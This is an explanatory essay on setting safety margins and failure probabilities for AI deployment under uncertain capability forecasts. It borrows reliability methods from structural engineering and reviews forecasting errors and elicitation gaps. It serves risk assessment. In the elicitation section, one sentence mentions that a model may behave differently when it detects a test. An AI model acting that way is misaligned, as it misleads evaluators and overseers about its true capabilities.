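# Choosing safety margins and target reliability for AI deployment when capability predictions are uncertain

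## What a safety margin is and how it relates to reliability

A safety margin is the gap a designer leaves between the load a system will probably face and the load at which it fails. Structural engineers have long calculated such margins. Companies that develop AI now need them too, because they also act on predictions that can be wrong.

A developer that trains a large AI model has to decide whether to release it and with which safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests, protection of the model's files against theft, or limits on who may use it. How much protection is enough depends on what the model can do. A model that can break into a hospital's network on its own needs far more precautions against cybercrime than one that can barely write a working program. The capability limit, L, is the level of capability above which the safeguards in place no longer keep the risk acceptable.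 A developer cannot measure L directly, but it can write a capability threshold into its policy, a stated level at which it must add stronger safeguards, and try to place that threshold near L.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published policies of this kind, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still describes all three in these terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats the thresholds as conditions for going ahead with a risky activity, so a developer may proceed if the model is below the threshold, or if it is above the threshold and adequate safety measures are in place. The thresholds are set on capability rather than risk largely because capability is easier to evaluate. A developer whose model is below the threshold can then argue that it poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried, which *Safety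 cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls an "inability argument".

That argument needs a figure for the model's capability, which is at least partly a prediction. Developers have to prepare safeguards before a model is finished, and no test before release covers everything users will try afterwards. So the developer predicts that the model will stay below L, and someone has to decide how far below is enough. A prediction just under L gives almost no protection, since a slight underestimate puts the model over. But a very large margin holds back useful models or makes the developer pay for safeguards it does not need yet. EU rules now include a duty to leave a margin, but deciding how large it should be is harder.

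### From a factor of safety to a failure probability

Engineers traditionally set a safety margin using a factor of safety, which is the load at which a part fails divided by the load the designer calculates for it. They require this ratio to be at least, say, 2. Elishakoff (2001), in *Interrelation Between Safety Factors and Reliability*, collected textbook definitions of the term for NASA, including one whose author thought "factor of ignorance" was a better name.

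Engineers kept the calculated stress below a preset fraction of the material's strength. *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion*, a 1980 report for the US National Bureau of Standards by Bruce Ellingwood and three colleagues, gives some of the fractions then in use, such as 0.66 of the yield strength for certain steel sections in bending, but only 0.2 to 0.25 of the short-term strength of small, defect-free specimens for timber. Engineers had set these values from experience and from their sense of how much each material varies.

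The same fraction gives different amounts of safety in different structures. Ellingwood and colleagues compare two concrete roofs designed for the same snow load with the same allowable stresses, one a heavy beam-and-slab roof and the other a much lighter folded plate. Engineers can calculate a roof's weight far more precisely than the weight of future snow, so the heavy roof, whose own weight makes up more of its load, is less likely to fail. The rule works even less well when two loads oppose each other. In their example of a structure whose own weight holds it down against the wind, the designer keeps the tension at half the material's strength, but a wind only 20 percent stronger than planned uses up the whole reserve. They mention the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England as an example.

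*Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* (1962) proposed the probability of failure as the only rational measure of safety. Strength and load both vary, so their ratio, the safety factor, varies too, and any single value for it gives only the middle of that distribution.

Limit state design, which most structural codes have since adopted, makes that proposal workable. A limit state is a condition in which a structure is no longer fit for its purpose, either because it has collapsed or because it sags, cracks or leaks. For a normal building, a standards committee lists these conditions and decides how much safety each one requires, and the designer then checks them in turn. In the version that Ellingwood and colleagues developed, the committee uses probability theory to choose a separate factor for each kind of load. Snow gets a factor of 1.6, for example, while the weight of the building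 gets 1.2 because it is more predictable. The designer doesn't have to work with probabilities, but the factors are now based on a probability of failure, so people can debate whether it is low enough.

Acar, Kale and Haftka, in *Effects of Error, Variability, Testing and Safety Factors on Aircraft Safety*, calculated that the traditional safety factor of 1.5 for aircraft structures, taken alone, corresponds to a failure probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Airliners are far safer than that. In their simple model, adding conservative material data and certification tests lowered the probability to about 1 in 10 million, and they suspect that further precautions, such as structural redundancy, account for the rest of the difference.

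Doorn and Hansson (2011) argue in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* that safety factors and probabilistic design complement each other, because in most applications nobody can supply an objective probability of failure, and a safety factor also guards against dangers that have no meaningful probability. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, regard such rules as methods for reaching decisions from incomplete data, which fits an AI developer's situation rather well. Using the same margin for every model would be defensible as a rule of thumb, but without an attached probability, nobody could say whether the margin was too small.

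### Prediction errors and the margin

To attach a probability, a developer has to look at how its past predictions turned out. Suppose it measures capability by the length of task a model can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would need. It counts in doublings, so a model that manages four-hour tasks is two doublings above one that manages one-hour tasks. The developer has predicted the capability of five earlier models and then measured it. In this invented example, the errors (actual capability minus predicted capability) were 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 1.1 and 0.4 doublings.

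Every error is positive, meaning each model was more capable than predicted. The average error, or bias, b, is 0.6 doublings, so a typical model handled tasks about one and a half times as long as the developer expected. The standard deviation of the errors around that average, σ, is 0.38 doublings, and the variance, σ², is about 0.145.

Engineers keep the same kind of record. Thoft-Christensen (2007), in *Papers*, expresses the error of a structural model as actual strength divided by predicted strength. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is the error in doublings. A positive error is good news for a beam, because the beam is stronger than predicted, but bad news for an AI model, because capability counts as part of the load.

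The safety margin, m, is the distance between predicted capability and the capability limit, L. Failure occurs when actual capability exceeds L. Failure makes harm possible but is not itself harm, since a model may exceed L for months without anyone misusing it. Similarly, in structural engineering, Ellingwood and colleagues use "failure" to mean reaching a limit state, which need not be a collapse.

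### How the margin fixes the failure probability

Actual capability is the predicted value plus e, the error of the next prediction. The limit is the predicted value plus the safety margin m. The model therefore exceeds the limit exactly when e is larger than m, and the failure probability is the probability that this happens.

Now suppose that errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean b and standard deviation σ. Subtracting b from the error and dividing by σ turns it into a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Failure then means that this variable exceeds (m − b)/σ. Engineers call that quantity the reliability index:

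β = (m − b)/σ

It is the number of standard deviations between the expected outcome and the limit. With Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and because the bell curve is symmetrical,

failure probability = Φ(−β)

Turned round, the relation gives the margin for any reliability index that the developer wants to reach:

m = b + βσ

The bias b corrects the prediction for systematic error, and only βσ protects against scatter. The target reliability is the highest failure probability that the decision-maker accepts, or the corresponding β. For a target of 1 in 1,000, β is 3.09. If we treat b = 0.6 and σ = 0.38 as exact, the margin is 0.6 + 3.09 × 0.38 = 1.77 doublings, a factor of about 3.4 in task length. If the safeguards were good enough for models that complete 16-hour tasks, the developer could rely on them only for a model with a predicted task length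 of 4.7 hours or less.

| Failure probability | Reliability index β | Margin in the example (doublings) | Margin as a factor in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.28 | 1.09 | 2.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 1.49 | 2.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 1.77 | 3.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 2.01 | 4.0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 2.41 | 5.3 |

A developer that added only its average past error as a margin would fail half the time, and one that added its worst past error, 1.1 doublings, would still fail about 9 percent of the time. A margin in doublings is a factor of safety on task length, and as with the two roofs, the same factor can give different reliability. If a second developer used the same factor of 3.4 and had the same bias, but its errors scattered twice as widely, its β would be 1.54 and its failure probability about 6 percent, roughly sixty times the first developer's.

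In the bottom rows of the table, going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 adds only 0.63 doublings to the margin. The increase is small because the normal curve falls very fast far from its mean, and five observations give almost no information about whether real errors do the same. Elishakoff worked out safety factors for several other distributions. For an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, his formula puts the 1-in-1,000 point 5.9 standard deviations above the mean instead of 3.09. With the bias and scatter of the example, exponentially distributed errors would require a margin of about 2.8 doublings, a factor of 7.

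The formula also does not reflect how bad a failure would be. Köhler (2020), in *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making*, notes that a structural designer who works to a required reliability does not explicitly represent the consequences of failure. Those consequences have to be considered earlier, when somebody chooses the target.

### Chance variation and lack of knowledge

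The standard deviation of 0.38 combines two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) separates chance variation ("aleatory" uncertainty), which no amount of data removes, from lack of knowledge ("epistemic" uncertainty), which shrinks as data come in. Wind on a building involves both, because gusts vary by chance and engineers have only limited records for estimating that variation. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) offers a practical test, which classes an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model.

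For an AI forecast, chance variation would include the differences between two training runs that follow the same recipe, which a forecaster can do little about. Model error is the part of the prediction error that comes from the forecasting method being wrong, such as drawing the trend line too flat, and a better method would reduce it. With five data points, it is hard to tell how much of the 0.38 comes from each.

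The split between systematic error and variability affects where a developer should put its effort. Acar and colleagues found that certification tests on aircraft help most when safety factors are low and when most of the uncertainty comes from systematic error. The split also affects how failures cluster. If a thousand bridges each have an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, about one will fail. If a thousand deployments all depend on one forecasting method that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being badly wrong, most likely none will fail, but if the method is badly wrong, a great many will fail together. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but society is unlikely to regard them as equivalent.

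It is also odd to speak of a probability here, because once an AI model exists and its safeguards are in place, it either exceeds the limit or does not. Structural engineers have debated the same problem about individual buildings for decades. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety treats the probabilities in its model code as degrees of belief, which are at most "best estimates" of real frequencies. In *Interpretation of probability in structural safety*, Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues (2025) stress that such values are conditional on a model and on the available observations. Ellingwood and colleagues went further and called the probability "notional" wherever the true distributions are uncertain, which makes it useful for little beyond comparing designs.

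A developer's figure of 1 in 1,000 should be read the same way. It follows from the error record and the assumed bell curve, and it would change if either changed. Li and colleagues show that if the mean and standard deviation are uncertain, the failure probability is uncertain too. For a record of five errors, this means that a margin of 1.77 doublings is too small.

### Where the comparison with structures holds and where it strains

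A structural engineer subtracts load from resistance and calculates how many standard deviations the expected difference lies above zero. The same calculation, with the capability limit in place of resistance and the model's capability in place of load, gives the β defined above.

The structural version is more general because it lets resistance vary as well. Li and colleagues give a small example: a resistance of 50 with standard deviation 10, against a load of 20 with standard deviation 4. The expected difference is 30, its standard deviation is the square root of 10² + 4², or about 10.8, and the failure probability is 0.27 percent. AI developers need this version because they do not know L exactly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer policy stating that for some capabilities the exact threshold is "not clear at present". If the developer in the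 running example were unsure of its limit by a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings, independently of its forecasting errors, the combined spread would rise from 0.38 to 0.48 doublings, and the margin for a 1-in-1,000 target would rise from 1.77 to about 2.1 doublings.

The comparison with structural engineering is weaker when it comes to how loads behave. Ellingwood and colleagues justify the use of probability theory by the "statistical regularity" of loads and strengths, which are uncertain but vary in a stable way. Unlike wind acting on a bridge, people who want to misuse a model search for the prompts and tools that will get more out of it, and they share what they find. The developer also reacts, because a comfortable margin on this year's model is a reason to train a stronger one next year or to spend less on safeguards. The margin may therefore alter the conditions that produced the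 past errors, and the standard formula has no term for this. It is hard to say how much this matters in practice, but it probably makes the calculated failure probability too low more often than too high.

The next difficulty is a lack of data. Thoft-Christensen observes that, in practice, estimating a distribution's parameters reliably takes very large samples. Engineers can crush hundreds of concrete specimens and consult decades of wind and snow records. An AI developer has a handful of earlier models, each trained somewhat differently from the one before, so even the five errors in the example may not come from the same distribution. Engineers could also learn from existing buildings. To choose reliability levels for their new load factors, Ellingwood and colleagues calculated β for designs under the codes of the day, which had presumably performed well, and used those values as a guide.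 AI deployment has no comparable set of cases with a long record of satisfactory service.

A margin measured in doublings makes sense only if capability is a single quantity, and it may not be. A model could be unremarkable at long software tasks but know an exceptional amount about pathogens. The safety case sketched in *Safety cases for frontier AI* therefore contains several capability "red lines", and the developer has to show that the system crosses none of them. Structural engineers treat this situation as a problem of system reliability, which the JCSS distinguishes from the reliability of a single component with one dominant failure mode.

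Suppose that a model has five separate limits, that crossing any one of them counts as failure, and that the developer holds the chance of crossing each to 1 in 1,000. The chance of crossing at least one is close to 1 in 200 if the errors are independent, and nearer to 1 in 1,000 if they rise and fall together. To keep the total at 1 in 1,000 in the independent case, the developer would have to hold the chance for each limit to about 1 in 5,000. With the example's error record, that requires a margin of 1.95 doublings on every scale. This assumes that each of the five capabilities has a usable scale and a record of past errors, but the example supplies these for only one.

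## How AI capabilities are forecast and how far the forecasts have missed

The five errors in the running example are fictional. To measure real errors, a developer has to predict capabilities by some method and check the predictions once the model exists. Forecasters calculate from the computing power used in training, fit a regression to existing models, extend a trend over time, or ask experts. Each method can be biased, and its errors vary from one forecast to the next. Because the causes of error differ between methods, one method's past errors are a poor guide to another's next error.

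### From computing power to loss, and from loss to a score

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns by predicting the next piece of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. To forecast the loss of a large model they plan to train, researchers train several small models and plot their loss against computing power on logarithmic axes. The points lie close to a straight line, called a scaling law, which the researchers extend to the large model. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes fits that hold over several orders of magnitude with only tiny deviations. Extending the line adds little error as long as the training recipe stays the same.

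But a developer can't state its capability limit in units of loss. It needs a second step that converts loss into a score on some task, such as the share of programming problems a model solves. A common choice is the curve

y = a·exp(c·x) + b

where x measures how badly the model predicts a sample of held-out text, y is the score, and the researchers fit a, b and c to their small models. (This b is just a constant of the curve, not the bias.) An error in x passes through the curve and comes out multiplied by the curve's slope, and the curve adds an error of its own:

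error in y ≈ slope × error in x + error of the curve

Where the curve is steep, a trivial miss in loss becomes a large miss in the score.

Ganguli and colleagues give an example from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that came in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got three-digit additions right less than 1 percent of the time. The 13-billion version was right 8 percent of the time and the 175-billion version 80 percent. Some of this jump may come from the scoring. Suppose the answer has four digits, the model gets each digit right independently, and only a fully correct answer counts. Scores of 1, 8 and 80 percent then correspond to 32, 53 and 95 percent accuracy per digit, which is a much steadier rise. A forecaster who had only the small models and their final scores would still have predicted a score near zero for the largest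 model, and underestimating a capability is the dangerous kind of error.

Predicting specific capabilities was still an open problem in 2024. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) contrasted pretraining loss, which is strongly predictable, with specific capabilities, on which the literature was much less conclusive. Part of the difficulty shows up in multiple-choice tests, where a model earns the point if it gives the right option more probability than any wrong one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 and the leading wrong answer 0.32, and a larger model raises the right answer to 0.35. The larger model gets the point if the wrong answer stays at 0.32, but not if it rises to 0.40. The right answer's probability increases by the same amount in both cases, so a forecaster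 who tracks only that probability can't tell them apart.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how often task scores can be predicted from loss. It re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported good results and sorted them by how scores changed as loss fell. Scores improved smoothly along the expected curve on only 18 tasks, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to interpret.

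Two research groups tested the same ten tasks, using some of the same training text, and got different trends on at least three of them. On one test of common-sense questions, the first group's results followed a clean scaling law, while the second group's went up and down. One known difference was that the second group offered fewer answer options. The choice of held-out text also matters, since switching from one sample to another reversed which training corpus looked better for a reading task.

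Many of these models were tiny by current standards (one of the two sets ran from 20 million to 1 billion parameters), and Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice. A developer with better methods may do better than 39 percent, but it would still have to show this for the task on which its capability limit depends.

Bias comes mainly from changes between the small models and the large one. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that loss corresponds to capability when size, architecture and training settings change, but only if the pretraining data stay fixed. Developers change their data all the time, presumably for the better, so a conversion from loss to score fitted on the old data will tend to predict too low a score. A curve of the wrong shape also causes bias. The forecast is too low if performance on a task jumps suddenly, and too high if performance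 gets worse with scale. Scatter comes from chance differences between training runs, noisy test scores, and fitting three constants to a handful of small models.

Some researchers predict scores directly from computing power, without first predicting loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to the best score that models reach at each level of compute. For closed frontier models with known compute, this curve was largely similar to a far more flexible one on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. That similarity supports the shape of the curve but doesn't measure how far a forecast would have missed.

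Outsiders can rarely run even this test now. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) checked public records on 62 AI systems and found no compute estimate for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed 2026 release in the sample. Developers know their own compute, so their private records are the useful ones for this method.

### A forecast about a safeguard

Scaling laws can also predict how well a safeguard will work. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, studied small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and flag, for example, harmful requests. A developer has to train a new probe for each new model and doesn't know beforehand how good it will be. They measure probe error on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. (It is one minus the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative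 one.)

The study covers 20 openly available models from five families, six tasks, two kinds of probe, and between 32 and a million labelled examples. With plenty of labels, probe error falls as a power law in model size. For one family and task, each doubling of size multiplies the error by 0.86. To test these laws as forecasts, the researchers fitted them to the smallest models in a family, using at least three, and predicted the probe error of the next larger one. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured value in 72 percent of cases and within 0.05 in 97 percent. A straight line through the two largest models in the fit, roughly what a practitioner might draw by eye, was within 0.02 in 54 percent. Fitting more model sizes improved the predictions. In one family, 7 of 12 were within 0.02 with three sizes, and 10 of 12 with six.

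This is a better test than most in the field, because the larger model was left out of the fit and there were many cases. Still, a miss of 0.02 can be large relative to the error being predicted. On the task of telling true statements from false ones, the largest model's probe had an error of 0.056, so a miss of 0.02 would be more than a third of that. Large misses are also more common than they would be under a normal distribution. If the misses were normally distributed around zero, 72 percent within 0.02 would imply a standard deviation of about 0.0185, and only 0.7 percent of misses would exceed 0.05. The reported share is 3 percent, about four times as high. Pooling easy and hard families could be enough to produce this difference, but a developer who used the normal distribution to estimate a 1-in-1,000 miss would still get too small a number.

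This forecast concerns the capability limit L rather than the model's capability, because L depends on how good the safeguards are. If a probe turns out worse than predicted, L falls and the margin shrinks. Nobody has worked out how to convert a probe error of 0.02 into doublings of task length, so a developer can't yet put Wu and Wei's figures into the formula for β. The developer could still use them to decide how far to trust a planned safeguard before the new model exists.

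### Regression across existing models

Training a series of small models of increasing size is expensive, and only the developer can do it for its own training method. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about 100 public models instead. They assume that a few underlying capabilities explain the scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities. Under this assumption, several abilities that had seemed to jump suddenly followed a smooth S-curve, and scores on simpler tests predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, taking actions with tools over many steps.

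*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six such methods. Two predict a benchmark score directly from training compute or release date. The other four first predict a general measure of capability and then convert it into the score. One of these measures is PC-1, the single number that best summarises a model's results on many benchmarks. The other is the model's Elo rating, which comes from a website where users pick the better of two models' answers.

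They tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method on the first group and predicted the second, then fitted on the first two and predicted the third, and so on. These are the errors for the best models of their time, on a scale where the maximum score is 1:

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
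|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best method typically missed by about 8 percentage points. When given each model's actual rating instead of a predicted one, the second step alone missed by 6.8 percentage points for PC-1 and 8.0 for Elo. Those two figures cover all the models, not just the best, so the comparison is loose, but it looks as though most of the error comes from converting general capability into a particular score, which is also the weak point in scaling laws.

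The figures in the table are root-mean-square errors. To get one, a forecaster squares each miss, averages the squares and takes the square root, and the signs disappear along the way:

(root-mean-square error)² = bias² + variance

The root-mean-square error in the running example is 0.69 doublings, most of it bias. A second forecaster with no bias and a standard deviation of 0.69 would have the same error, but would need a margin of 2.13 doublings instead of 1.77 to meet a 1-in-1,000 target. A developer therefore can't recover the bias b and standard deviation σ from a published root-mean-square error alone.

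Forecast errors in percentage points are also hard to compare. On an S-shaped curve, scores change about five times as fast with capability at 50 percent as at 95 percent. A two-point miss near 95 percent can therefore reflect as large a misjudgement of capability as a ten-point miss near 50 percent.

Regression forecasts are also biased when new models differ from old ones. Pimpale and colleagues point out that predicting from compute within known model families ignores better algorithms in later families, so it will underestimate future scores. Almost all of their data came from models whose progress depended on pretraining, and they warn that models trained to reason at length before answering could score higher than forecast.

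A developer that already has the finished model can predict its benchmark scores much more accurately. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tests BenchPress, a system that fills in a model's missing scores from those already measured. The test covered 27 models, chosen by release date and amount of data before anyone looked at the errors. For each one, BenchPress could learn only from earlier models. With five of the new model's scores revealed, predictions of the others came within 4.83 points, and with ten revealed, within 2.57. These are medians over ten random choices of which scores to reveal, so an unlucky choice would do worse. A few measurements of the new model improved predictions more than extra historical models did. But a developer that has to build safeguards before training ends doesn't have those measurements yet.

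*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests several ways of predicting capability from models' answers on benchmarks that have become too easy. For every method except one, in which an AI judge compares two models' answers side by side, the error grew as the new model moved further above the strongest model in the reference set. The model whose capability worries a developer most is usually stronger than any in the developer's data, so an average error over ordinary models will make the forecast look more accurate than it is.

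### Extending a trend in time

The simplest forecast predicts a model's capability from its release date alone. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete, using a method described in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). METR records how long each of 228 tasks takes a professional software engineer, runs each model on the tasks repeatedly, and fits a curve of success against task length. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50 percent, which is 4 minutes for GPT-4. On a logarithmic scale, horizons plotted against release dates lie near a straight line, and the slope gives their doubling time.

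The estimated growth rate of AI time horizons depends on the trend's start date. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives a doubling time of roughly 200 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Over a year, these rates would multiply the time horizon by about 3.5, 7 and 17 respectively.

| Trend | Doubling time | Doublings in one year | Growth factor in one year |
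|---|---|---|---|
| METR, models since 2019 | about 200 days | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| METR, models since 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| METR, models since 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 | 17 |
| Without written reasoning, central estimate | 373 days | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Without written reasoning, fast end of the interval | 167 days | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| Without written reasoning, slow end of the interval | 691 days | 0.5 | 1.4 |

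The first and third rows differ by 2.3 doublings after a year, which is more than the 1.77-doubling margin in the running example. A developer that relied on the long-run trend when the faster one was true would have used up its margin within the year, even with no other forecast error.

The lower half of the table comes from *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates time horizons for models that must answer without first writing out their reasoning. At the fast end of the 95 percent interval, horizons double four times as often as at the slow end. The estimate was also sensitive to the inclusion of two old models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Very weak models have horizons close to zero, so the analyst has to set a minimum value. The doubling time changed steadily with that minimum when the two models were in the data, but barely changed when they were left out.

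The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, first estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete doubled every eight months. It later shortened this estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded even the faster trend.

All these revisions went in the same direction, but forecasts based on trends can also be too high. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one capability score and finds that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Its naive forecast adds 1.8 units over three years, with the caveat that slower growth in computing power could reduce this. A straight-line forecast doesn't model what drives progress, so its predictions will all be too low if progress speeds up and all too high if money or chips run short.

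Uncertainty about the slope also makes scatter grow with distance. Let σ₀ be the scatter of individual models around the trend, σₛ the uncertainty of the slope in doublings per year, and h the number of years ahead. If the two are independent,

σ² = σ₀² + h²σₛ²

If σ₀ = 0.3 and σₛ = 0.4, both invented values, the standard deviation three months ahead is 0.32 doublings, nearly all of it from individual models. Two years ahead it is 0.85 doublings, and most of it comes from the slope. This developer could learn almost nothing from a record of three-month forecasts about how wrong a two-year forecast can be. Pimpale and colleagues have this problem because some of their test windows lasted only two months, and they acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer periods.

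They nevertheless published forecasts about a year ahead. They predicted that in January 2026 agents would solve 54 percent of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with a simple set-up and 87 percent with the best available one. The two forecasts differ in elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing time used to bring out a model's full capability in a test. When they wrote, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent with their simple set-up and 62 percent with the best public one. This 29-point gap is about three times the error of their chosen method in the backtest, so anyone who scores the forecast has to specify the elicitation first.

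Their date ranges are even wider. They expected agents to match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, around December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

A forecast can also appear wrong because the measuring instrument has changed. METR replaced version 1.0 of its task suite with version 1.1, and Costa compared the seven systems measured on both. One doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95 percent interval 1.02 to 1.39). If a developer had correctly predicted five doublings on the old scale, the new scale would show six, and the forecast would appear to be off by one doubling. Stretching the scale this much also shortens the measured doubling time by about a sixth, with no change in any model. Seven systems are too few to estimate the factor precisely, and Costa calculates that reliably detecting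 a 10 percent stretch would take about 31.

### Expert judgement and the direction of the miss

Experts can take account of things that no trend line includes, such as a new training method or a shortage of chips. Their forecasts scatter because people weigh these things differently, and averaging removes some of the scatter. It can't remove the errors they share. If n experts each have a standard deviation of σ and any two of their errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

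σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the correlation between experts' errors is ρ = 0.5 and each expert's error has standard deviation σ, the error of a hundred experts' average forecast has a standard deviation of 0.71σ, and a million experts would barely lower it. Such correlation is likely because forecasters read the same few charts. In Costa's sample, 52 of the 71 substantive quantitative results came from METR's programme, and he stresses that these are not 52 independent replications.

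If forecasters were always wrong in the same direction, a developer with no record of its own could assume that its bias had the same sign as theirs. Work by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, gives some support for such a pattern. In 2026 the Institute judged from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress, which is a positive bias like the one in the running example.

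Other forecasts have overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, predicted faster progress than has occurred. On Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from volunteers, the expected date for "weakly general AI" has moved later, and was August 2028 as of July 2026. A move to a later date means the earlier forecast put capability too high, so its error is negative.

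The type of question probably explains part of this. Developers work directly on benchmark scores, and a single score can rise sharply once they find the right method. The Metaculus question requires one system to pass several different tests, so the last one passed sets the date. The people who wrote a scenario about very fast progress also differ from a broad panel of experts. None of this is well established, and with so few forecasts it would be easy to find a pattern that isn't there.

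Wrongly reducing a safety margin is worse than wrongly enlarging it. A developer that enlarges its margin to correct for a positive bias that doesn't exist loses some time or money. A developer that reduces its margin because a famous scenario predicted faster progress than occurred may end up with a model above the limit. The evidence doesn't justify assuming a negative bias based on public forecasts, and it supports a positive one only for benchmark scores in a period when progress was speeding up.

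### Which past errors can serve as a record

To estimate b and σ, a developer needs errors from past forecasts that resemble its next one. Those forecasts must have been made before the results were known. In a backtest, researchers know the outcomes while they choose their method, so the 0.082 error of the best of six methods probably somewhat understates the error to expect on a real forecast. The errors must also show whether each forecast was too high or too low, use a scale on which the developer can place its capability limit, and come from forecasts made about as far ahead as the next one.

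Few published figures meet these conditions. Wu and Wei's come closest because they cover many predictions of the next larger model, but they concern probes on open models, and the headline shares give only the size of each miss. The BenchPress errors could help a developer estimate a finished model's missing benchmark scores from those it already has, but they would greatly understate the error in predicting a model that doesn't exist yet. The agent backtests give a rough idea of scatter over a few months, in units that don't convert easily into doublings.

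The changes in METR's doubling time come from fitting different stretches of one set of measurements, so they are not forecast errors and should not be counted as three separate observations. A developer can still use them to estimate how biased a trend forecast might be. The slopes since 2023 and since 2024 differ by 1.3 doublings a year, and a developer that relies on either should be prepared to be wrong by about that much. Dates from expert surveys are less useful, since nobody knows how many doublings of task length correspond to a two-year slip in the date for "weakly general AI".

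A developer's best source of data on forecast errors is its own log, because it has details of the compute, data and test set-up that outsiders lack. Costa allows that private records may be much denser than public ones. Before training ends, the developer should record the predicted capability, the date, the version of the test and the elicitation method. When the test changes, it has to run some older models on the new version so that old entries can still be compared with new ones. Even a careful developer that trains two or three large models a year would take about two years to collect five errors.

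## Why a tested model may be more capable than its test results show

A log of forecast errors, like the five errors in the running example, compares predictions with test results, which can understate what a model can do. A model that completes a task in a test has the ability, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have had poor tools, too little computing time or a badly worded prompt. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether a test has brought out everything the model can do.

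For example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of one class of software flaws in a 2024 security test. Another team then gave it a new harness, the software that passes a model its task, runs its tools and controls what it can remember. With it, the same model exploited 71 percent of the flaws on the first attempt, and all of them when allowed several attempts.

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model could do with the best methods available at the time of the test and what the test measured. Capability can also grow after the test, when people find better tools or fine-tune the model. The test tasks may differ from real use, and the model may behave differently when it detects a test.

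### Weak elicitation

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, scored by how few actions a player needs compared with humans. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's flagship model under two harnesses on the same day in September 2026. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to write notes on anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and summarises long histories.

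| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was 62.7 percent in the Standard harness and 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter, and the higher score cost less to obtain. Even with reasoning effort set to none, the model scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Many news reports compared the 99.9 percent with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 percent.

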